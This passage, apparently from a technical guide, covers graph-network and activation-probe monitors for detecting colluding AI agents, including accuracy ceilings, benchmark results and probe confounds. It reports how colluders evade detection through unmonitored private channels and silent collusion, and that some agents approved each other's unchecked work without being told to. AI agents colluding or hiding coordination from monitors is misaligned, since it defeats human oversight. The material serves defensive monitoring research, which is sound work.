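Agents would not be organised this way for any ordinary task. The construction matters to a buyer mainly because it shows that no network on tuples of a fixed size can separate all graphs.

### What happened with money laundering

Egressy and colleagues tested whether extra components help in a real detection problem. Their graphs show payments between accounts, and some laundering schemes have a typical shape. In a scatter-gather scheme, one account pays several intermediaries, which all pass the money on to the same recipient. The detectors combined three components:

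- reverse messages, which let an account collect from the accounts it pays as well as from those that pay it
- port numbers, where each account numbers its partners by the time of their first transaction
- ego IDs, which mark the account at the centre of the neighbourhood under examination

In theory, the combination can detect any pattern in a connected graph, because it lets the network give every account its own identifier. The marked account starts with the identifier 1. Each account that has an identifier proposes one to each of its partners by adding the link's port number to its own identifier, and each partner keeps the smallest proposal.

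The table shows F1 scores in percent for the GIN architecture as each component is added. The first two columns report results on random graphs, the third on a simulated bank network with five million transactions, and the last on a real dataset of phishing accounts on the Ethereum network.

| Network | Cycles of four | Scatter-gather | Laundering | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 50.8 | 69.3 | 28.7 | 26.9 |
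| plus reverse messages | 69.1 | 65.8 | 46.8 | 36.9 |
| plus port numbers | 69.0 | 67.8 | 56.9 | 42.5 |
| plus ego IDs | 97.5 | 97.4 | 57.2 | 42.9 |

The last step, adding ego IDs, improved detection on the random graphs, as the theory predicts, but barely helped on the laundering and phishing data. The models used on the laundering data had only two layers, so they couldn't follow long cycles. Many illicit transactions also belonged to no pattern, and the full model found only 1.9% of those, compared with 90% of the ones in scatter-gather schemes.

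Much of the improvement on laundering didn't require going beyond colour refinement. PNA, an architecture that combines several AGG functions, scored 56.8% without any of the three components, although it has the same limit as GIN. The best network, PNA with all three components and link-vector updates, reached 68.2%.

In practice, adding random identifiers alone slightly lowered GIN's scores, to 46.7% on cycles of four and 66.0% on scatter-gather.

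Even the successful combination needed a lot of training data. When Egressy and colleagues trained it on a graph of 1,024 nodes, it scored 65.2% on cycles of four, and it needed 16,384 nodes to reach 99.7%. The three components also increased training time on the laundering data from about half an hour to 3.6 hours, and the reverse messages caused nearly all of that increase.

### The case against buying more power

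In the cycle-counting experiment mentioned earlier, Maskey and colleagues labelled random graphs by whether their triangles and rings of four together exceeded the median number. All the networks fitted their training graphs almost perfectly, but they did not do equally well on new ones:

| Network | Accuracy on new graphs |
|---|---|
| Plain message passing | 84.9% |
| With triangle counts | 86.6% |
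| With counts of triangles and rings of four | 97.9% |
| With counts of rings up to length seven | 96.6% |
| Marked or altered copies of the graph | 86.2% |
| Most expressive network on pairs | 84.5% |

The comparison favours the third network because its extra features are the numbers that determine the label. The most expressive network did about as well as plain message passing, given the spread between test runs, so its extra power neither helped nor hurt here. A builder who knows which pattern matters gains more by supplying its count as a feature than by using a network that could in principle work it out.

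In the theory behind the experiment, test error depends partly on how far the new graphs are from the training graphs, as measured by the features the network can distinguish. Adding features unrelated to the label increases this distance. Maskey and colleagues caution that their bounds are qualitative guidelines and don't predict actual error rates.

Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, give a simpler bound. Suppose m training graphs fall into p classes that the network can't separate internally. Then the network's ability to fit random labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, is at most

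√( p / m )

If 1,000 logs from a few templates fall into 40 classes, the bound is 0.2. If a stronger architecture or a set of identifiers puts every log in its own class, the bound rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. Text embeddings have the same effect. With a weaker guarantee, the builder has to rely on tests with fresh logs, though the monitor won't necessarily do worse.

Kemper, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2025), in *What Expressivity Theory Misses*, object that expressive power is the wrong thing to measure. Proofs of what a network can do assume that it passes on every message without loss, while trained networks blur and squeeze information. Kemper and colleagues therefore modify colour refinement so that each message survives only with probability 1 / (number of the recipient's contacts + 1). They define the difficulty of a task as

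−log( probability that the surviving messages determine the answer )

A task that colour refinement can't solve has infinite difficulty, so the theorem still holds, but solvable tasks now differ in difficulty too. Suppose every agent has four contacts, and a monitor needs a fact from an agent five steps away, with only one route between them. Each step succeeds with probability 1/5, so the fact arrives on average once in 3,125 attempts.

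In experiments with five-layer networks, the only architecture that carried information over five steps was one with an artificial node linked to all the other nodes. Adding this node doesn't help a network distinguish more graphs, but it puts every pair of nodes within two steps of each other, and the network that had it outperformed strictly more expressive ones.

Another task was to list all the nodes on a ring. Every node had a unique label, so plain message passing could solve it in theory, but networks built around rings still did much better. They also did better at predicting properties of real molecules, although colour refinement already separates almost all graphs in that dataset. Kemper and colleagues conclude that these networks succeed because their design suits the task.

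Their measure leaves out how training works, and they recommend it for comparing architectures, not for deciding whether an architecture can solve a task. They also argue that merged graphs are rare in practice, because real graphs are irregular and carry rich features. This is a good reason not to add extra power to a monitor that reads text, but a weaker one when the log contains only links between identical agents, since templates often produce regular graphs.

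### Searching for the pattern directly

For a group of tens of agents, a builder may not need a more powerful network, because a program can search for the pattern directly. Among 50 agents there are 230,300 groups of four, and checking all six possible links in each takes at most 1.4 million lookups, which a laptop can do in under a second. If each agent has six contacts, finding every ring of six means following 187,500 paths of five steps and checking whether the first and last agents in each are linked.

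By comparison, a network that operates on pairs of agents takes 125,000 steps per layer for the same group. With vectors of 64 numbers, that is at least eight million operations per layer, and the network would still need training. It also couldn't tell the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, which a direct search can do by checking 1,820 sets of four nodes in each.

Exact search takes a lot of computation when the group is large and dense, or when the pattern involves many agents. The kind of clique search GroupGuard uses is still feasible for 50 agents, where a graph has at most 86 million cliques that no other agent could join, and usually far fewer. For 200 agents, the worst case is infeasible. Exact search can handle much larger graphs if they are sparse. Egressy and colleagues used it to count laundering patterns among millions of transactions, restricting the search to limited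 time windows when that helped.

Using those counts, XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, scored 63.2% on the laundering data in the table, compared with 57.2% for GIN with all three components. This comparison somewhat favors the counts, because they covered almost exactly the patterns that the simulator used to generate laundering. On the phishing accounts, where nobody knew the patterns in advance, XGBoost scored 49.4% and the best network scored 66.6%.

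A search finds every instance of a pattern, including the harmless ones. Egressy and colleagues note that laundering patterns are also common among innocent transactions, and the same is likely true of agents who review each other's work. The builder can therefore use the exact pattern counts as features alongside the agents' text and train a classifier to learn which combinations are suspicious. If the classifier flags a few agents, the builder can mark them and run an ordinary network to score them as a group, which takes little compute.

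## Testing whether the limit is what makes a monitor fail

A more expressive architecture helps only if the monitor's errors come from graphs it cannot tell apart. The errors may instead come from missing records, poor training data or labels that can be predicted from a shortcut, and a new architecture won't fix those. A builder can find the cause with a few hundred labelled episodes, starting with a calculation that needs no training.

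### Computing the best possible accuracy

The calculation gives a ceiling, which is the highest accuracy that any message-passing monitor with the same features and number of layers could reach on those episodes:

1. Give each agent a starting colour that stands for exactly the features the monitor receives, and label the links in the same way.
2. Run as many rounds of colour refinement as the monitor has layers, with one set of colour names for all episodes.
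3. Count the agents of each colour in each episode, and put episodes with identical counts in the same class.
4. Count the honest and the colluding episodes in each class. The monitor gives them all the same score, so at best it is right about the larger group.
5. Add up the larger groups and divide by the number of episodes.

Take an invented set of 200 episodes, 120 honest and 80 colluding. Suppose 150 of them each fall in a class of their own, while the other 50 share one class that contains 35 honest episodes and 15 colluding ones. A monitor could get all 150 right, but only 35 of the 50:

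ceiling = (150 + 35) / 200 = 92.5%

If a monitor without random components scores above its ceiling, it must be using information the builder left out of the calculation, such as the order of the agents in the log.

At a strict false-alarm rate, the best possible monitor for the same classes catches the 65 colluding episodes outside the shared class, or 81% of all 80, without any false alarms. To catch the other 15, it has to flag the whole shared class, including 35 of the 120 honest episodes, which raises its false-alarm rate to 29%. Its AUROC is still 0.97 because the only ties are between the 15 colluding and 35 honest episodes in that class.

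If the monitor scores individual agents, the builder groups agents by colour instead of grouping episodes. In the committee of five without features, all five agents have the same colour and two of them collude, so the monitor can be at most 60% accurate, which is what it would score by never flagging anyone.

The limit may not account for all of the missing 7.5 points. Refinement may merge some episodes in the shared class whose graphs differ, while others may be exact copies of each other. Suppose 30 of the 50 are rings of six, 28 honest and 2 colluding, and the other 20 are pairs of triangles, 7 honest and 13 colluding. A network that could distinguish rings from triangles would classify 28 + 13 = 41 of them correctly instead of 35, which would raise the ceiling to 95.5%. The limit therefore accounts for six of the 15 errors. The other nine episodes have the same record as episodes with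 the opposite label, and only additional data could separate them.

Suppose the real monitor makes 40 errors, 15 of them in the shared class. Separating the merged graphs would fix at most six of the 40. The 25 errors outside the class are on episodes that the monitor could already have classified correctly with different weights.

### Why a ceiling of 100% can prove little

When a monitor reads text embeddings, almost every episode is the only one in its class. The ceiling is then 100%, and would be even if the labels were random. It shows that some setting of the weights fits these episodes, possibly by memorising them, but not how well the monitor would do on new ones.

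The invented example has a milder version of this problem. Three quarters of its episodes count as correct only because no other episode in the set matches them. Randomly shuffling the 200 labels and repeating the calculation gives a ceiling of about 90%, so the original 92.5% is barely informative. A builder should therefore also compute the shuffled ceiling and report the share of episodes that are alone in their class.

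It also helps to repeat the calculation with fewer features, first with none, then with roles, then with roles plus text, treating near-identical embeddings as equal. If the ceiling is 70% with roles and 100% with exact embeddings, the monitor can exceed 70% only by using differences in wording, and the builder has to test whether those differences are reliable.

### Ceilings on standard datasets

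Zopf introduced this test and ran it on the eleven standard collections of graphs mentioned earlier. Some of the results appear below, next to the accuracy that a trained one-layer GIN reached when the aim was only to fit the data:

| Collection | Ceiling, features only | Ceiling, links only, one round | Ceiling, both, one round | Trained GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES (proteins, six classes) | 81.3% | 98.8% | 100% | 99.5% |
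| NCI1 (molecules) | 91.3% | 85.2% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 93.1% | 91.5% | 95.7% | 100% |
| IMDB-B (film data, two classes) | no features | 88.6% | no features | 73.7% |
| REDDIT-M-5K (discussions, five classes) | no features | 100% | no features | 57.3% |

Merging graphs does little harm when they have the same label. On MUTAG, one round identifies only 32% of the graphs that differ, but the ceiling is still 95.7%.

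A ceiling can also be low because identical graphs have conflicting labels. On IMDB-B, refinement separates all graphs that differ, so these conflicts account for the entire 11.4-point gap between the ceiling and 100%. The three-class version of the same data has a ceiling of only 63.3% for the same reason.

On REDDIT-M-5K, the ceiling is 100%, but GIN fitted only 57.3% of the graphs, and a simple network given the refinement colours directly fitted 59.7%. The colours contained everything needed for a perfect score, so the problem here was training.

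The MUTAG result for GIN is odd because a one-layer network can't exceed the ceiling for one round if both use the same inputs. The network and the calculation must have differed in some way, and a builder should find out how before relying on an audit.

Zopf concluded that the limit doesn't hold message-passing networks back in practice. This conclusion is convincing for these collections, but the regular templates described earlier are a reason to doubt that it applies to logs of identical agents without text.

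The later paper *WL Tests Are Far from All We Need* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2024) implies that the ceiling may be too high, because it ignores the extra layers that a single round can require. A monitor can therefore fall short of its ceiling because it is too small, even with perfect training.

### Matched pairs, missing features and rewired links

The ceiling depends only on the data and the architecture. A builder can run three experiments on a particular monitor to find out how it behaves.

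The simplest test uses pairs of graphs that refinement cannot separate, such as two closed cells of four agents and a cube of eight. If all eight agents have the same text, the monitor should give both systems the same score, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the proof doesn't cover some component of the monitor. The builder then assigns the same eight real texts to the agents in both graphs, repeats this with many sets of texts, and trains the monitor to tell the cells from the cube. If it succeeds on texts it hasn't seen, that would show that text lifts the limit in practice as well as in theory. The test should also include a pair that refinement can separate, such as a chain and a star. If the monitor fails on that pair, it is losing information that message passing could have kept, perhaps because it averages over neighbours.

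The builder can also retrain the monitor once without text and once without links, and compare both versions with the full one. Simply blanking those inputs in the trained monitor would give it data unlike any it has seen, which could lower its accuracy for that reason alone. If the version without links does as well as the full monitor, the graph adds nothing on this task, and the limit can't explain the full monitor's errors.

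Finally, the builder can rewire the links while keeping every agent's features fixed. In the ring of six, replacing the links 3–4 and 6–1 with 3–1 and 6–4 produces the two triangles. Exchanging ends between links whose ends have matching final colours, as here, leaves all colours unchanged, so a monitor that the proof covers must give the same score before and after. The builder can instead exchange the ends of randomly chosen links, which keeps each agent's number of contacts but destroys most other structure. If the monitor's AUROC is the same on these logs as on the originals, the monitor was using little about the wiring beyond contact counts. A drop in AUROC is harder to interpret, because an agent's text may now refer to a conversation that the rewired graph doesn't contain.

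| Result | Likely source of the errors | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling, different graphs in the mixed classes | The limit | A feature or component that separates those graphs |
| Low ceiling, exact copies in the mixed classes | Missing records | Logging more |
| High ceiling, many errors on training episodes | Training, or a network that is too small | Better training or a larger network |
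| High ceiling, errors mostly on new episodes | Training data | More varied episodes |
| Same accuracy without links | Text, labels or training | Better features before a better graph network |

These causes can occur together, so the number of errors each one accounts for matters more than whether it is present.

### What benchmarks show about links

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare graph-based detectors with simpler methods. Both concern agents that fail at their tasks, not agents that collude. Neither was designed to test the limit, but both show how much the links contribute when a detector also has other data.

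Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBENCH*, had teams of agents solve puzzles in a simulated escape room. Every action had a known correct result, so a program could label it without human judgement. The evaluation covered 25 detection methods and 17,180 actions, about a fifth of them wrong. These are AUROCs for some of the methods:

| Training data | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | XGBoost | 0.88 |
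| All labels | Random Forest | 0.86 |
| All labels | G-Safeguard | 0.83 |
| 5% of the wrong actions labelled | G-Safeguard | 0.80 |
| Correct actions only | DOMINANT | 0.70 |
| Correct actions only | TAM | 0.42 |
| None | Best language model as judge | 0.60 |

XGBoost and Random Forest, which did best, both use decision trees and read a table of data such as token counts and text embeddings, without a graph. This suggests that most of the useful information was probably in the record of each action, and that making G-Safeguard more expressive would be unlikely to close the gap. DOMINANT and TAM both use graphs, but one did reasonably well and the other did worse than chance.

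Some errors were hard for nearly every method to detect. When an agent chose the wrong puzzle to work on next, the average AUROC across methods was 0.51. Spotting such a mistake requires knowing how the puzzles depend on each other, which may not be clear from an agent's message. Ma and colleagues also found that detection varied with the language model the agents ran on, so a builder should rerun the audit after changing models.

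Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, tested the value of links more directly. The nodes in their graphs are the steps of a run, and each link shows that one step depends on an earlier one. They predicted failure from the size of the run, then added features that describe the dependencies, such as how dense they are. The table shows how much AUROC rose on SWE-Gym, a set of 376 software engineering runs, and on tau-bench, a set of 660 runs in which agents use tools to help simulated users:

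| Runs | Gain if size has a straight-line effect | Gain if size can have a curved effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | +0.147 | −0.005 |
| tau-bench | +0.046 | +0.045 |

Failed runs on SWE-Gym tend to be shorter. A linear model captures this poorly, and the dependency features seem to have compensated for that. When the model can fit a flexible curve, the gain from those features disappears, although the 95% interval of −0.026 to +0.015 is consistent with a small effect in either direction. On tau-bench, size predicts failure poorly and the gain remains. So a builder who finds that links improve a monitor should check whether a flexible model of group size and message count does just as well.

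In the same benchmark, an adapted version of G-Safeguard scored 0.824 on SWE-Gym and a linear model with hand-built graph features scored 0.819, a difference too small to show which was better. Four other graph detectors, trained without labels, varied far more from one random start to the next than G-Safeguard did. One of them had the highest single score in the table, 0.850, but a lower average over twenty starts. An audit should repeat each comparison with several random starts, or it may mistake noise for the effect of rewiring.

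Zhao and colleagues also found a shortcut in their own data for the task of spotting tools that an agent has permission to use but doesn't need. In one of six sources, the needed tool always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged everything after the first entry found all 510 unneeded tools with no false alarms. Graph datasets can have similar shortcuts, for example if every colluding episode has one more agent than the honest ones. The ceiling for zero rounds and no features uses only the number of agents, so it reveals this shortcut.

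Builders who lack labelled episodes can generate them with *GAMMAF* (2026), an open-source platform that produces synthetic interactions between agents and tests graph-based defences on them. For an audit, builders would need to make sure the data include merged pairs.

### When the evidence never reaches the graph

Collusion can leave no trace in the graph. In the committees of Mohsin and Rahman, for example, all groups of the same size have the same public graph. Their main evaluation set contains 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 harmless episodes. If the mix of the two is the same for every group size, a monitor without text or other features can be at most 1,900 / 2,900 = 65.5% accurate, even with a more expressive network. It can reach that accuracy by labeling every episode harmless.

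The colluders' private channel is missing from the log. Rose and colleagues likewise let colluders talk in an unmonitored group channel before the public discussion begins. Builders can look for such gaps by listing every place where agents can leave something for each other to read, including shared files, and checking whether the log covers each one.

The public text may not help much either. Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message argued for, and its labels matched the majority of three human readers on 97% of a sample. They then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At one false alarm per hundred harmless groups, it caught 5% of the attempts and none of the silent ones, the 57% in which no colluder argued for the wrong option in public. In a second task, where agents review code changes that contain a hidden flaw, 52% of attempts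 were silent, and the classifier caught 36% of all attempts.

The paper presents the classifier as an upper bound on what the public record reveals, but the bound applies only to monitors that read stated positions. A simple word-count classifier caught 20% of the committee attempts, and a language model that read the conversation caught 25%, so tone or phrasing must carry some evidence that the positions don't. Most silent attempts failed to swing the vote, and they made up only 19% of successful attempts.

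### What activation probes read

If the log and the text contain too little information, a monitor can use the agents' internal activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it generates text. A small classifier trained on these numbers is called an activation probe. Mohsin and Rahman trained one that caught 86% of committee attempts at one false alarm per hundred, far more than any text monitor. It separated colluders from agents that had received the same instruction but refused it, with an AUROC of 1.00.

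They then removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input and reran it on the same public messages. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.61. It had mostly been detecting the instruction and the note that told some agents they had declined it. Part of the drop may be due to unfamiliar inputs, but the probe also flagged 59% of the episodes in which agents had the instruction and never acted on it, which supports the same conclusion.

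Some information about the decision remains. Another probe, trained on agents that all received the same prompt and chose freely whether to join, kept an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its best version caught 45% of attempts.

A builder could attach such probe scores to a graph as node features. Nearly every episode would then be the only one in its class, and the ceiling would rise to 100%. The monitor might still flag agents that refused to collude, and neither the ceiling nor a more expressive network would show why.

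Mohsin and Rahman propose a series of controls that expose such mistakes. Most of them also work for graph monitors:

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Score groups before the vote | A rule that flags any vote for the wrong option went from an AUROC of 0.990 to catching nothing |
| Include agents that refused | Their version of AcMAS, a published activation detector, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers |
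| Remove the instruction | The strongest probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 |
| Use only message length, speaking position, message count and group size | AUROC of 0.883 against ordinary agents, but 0.542 against refusers |
| Move the detector to a different task | A threshold set for 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other |

The test with message counts and positions is especially relevant here because a graph monitor can often extract such data from the log even without text. The monitor could score close to 0.9 against ordinary agents and appear to detect a pattern of coordination when it was detecting a side effect of the extra instruction.

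Another control uses additional training to put the goal in the model's weights, so no prompt mentions collusion. The strongest probe separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its usual threshold, it flagged 21% of groups whose agents had received honest training of the same kind, so an operator would have to recalibrate the probe.

It is less clear whether probes work when nobody tells the agents to collude. On NARCBench, a benchmark by Rose and colleagues, probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on committees like those they were trained on. On different tasks, such as sabotaging a code review, the best method caught 38% of the attempts by one model, Llama-3.1-70B, at a 1% false alarm rate. Rose and colleagues also tested pairs of agents that had to approve each other's work without seeing enough of it to check. Some agents approved it anyway, without being told to.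 Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. The agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 such episodes, and Rose and colleagues can't say how many were deliberate and how many were bad judgement.

### Searching for the colluding subset

Once every agent has a score, a monitor can search for the group that stands out. The search by Mohsin and Rahman mentioned earlier compares a possible coalition C with everyone else:

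S(C) = ( average score in C − average score of the rest ) / √( 1/|C| + 1/|rest| )

The denominator corrects for size, since the average of a very small set varies more by chance. Suppose five agents score 0.2, 3.1, 0.4, 2.9 and 0.0. The monitor has to check only the highest scorers of each size:

| Coalition | Average inside | Average outside | S(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | 3.10 | 0.88 | 1.99 |
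| Agents 2 and 4 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 3.07 |
| Agents 2, 3 and 4 | 2.13 | 0.10 | 2.23 |
| Agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.65 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

The monitor flags agents 2 and 4 and uses 3.07 as the group's risk score. It works without being given the coalition's size. A variant instead estimates how much more likely each agent's score is for a colluder than for an honest agent, then adds up the evidence from the agents whose scores are more likely for a colluder.

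With scores from the strongest probe, the search identified the colluders almost perfectly before the vote. With scores from a text classifier, the overlap between the agents it identified and the real colluders was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. The search can't be better than the scores it starts from, and the probe's scores mostly reflected which agents had received the instruction. When used to raise an alarm, the search caught 76% of attempts, while taking the highest score in the group caught 86%. The search doesn't use the links between agents, so a more expressive graph network could improve it only by supplying better scores.
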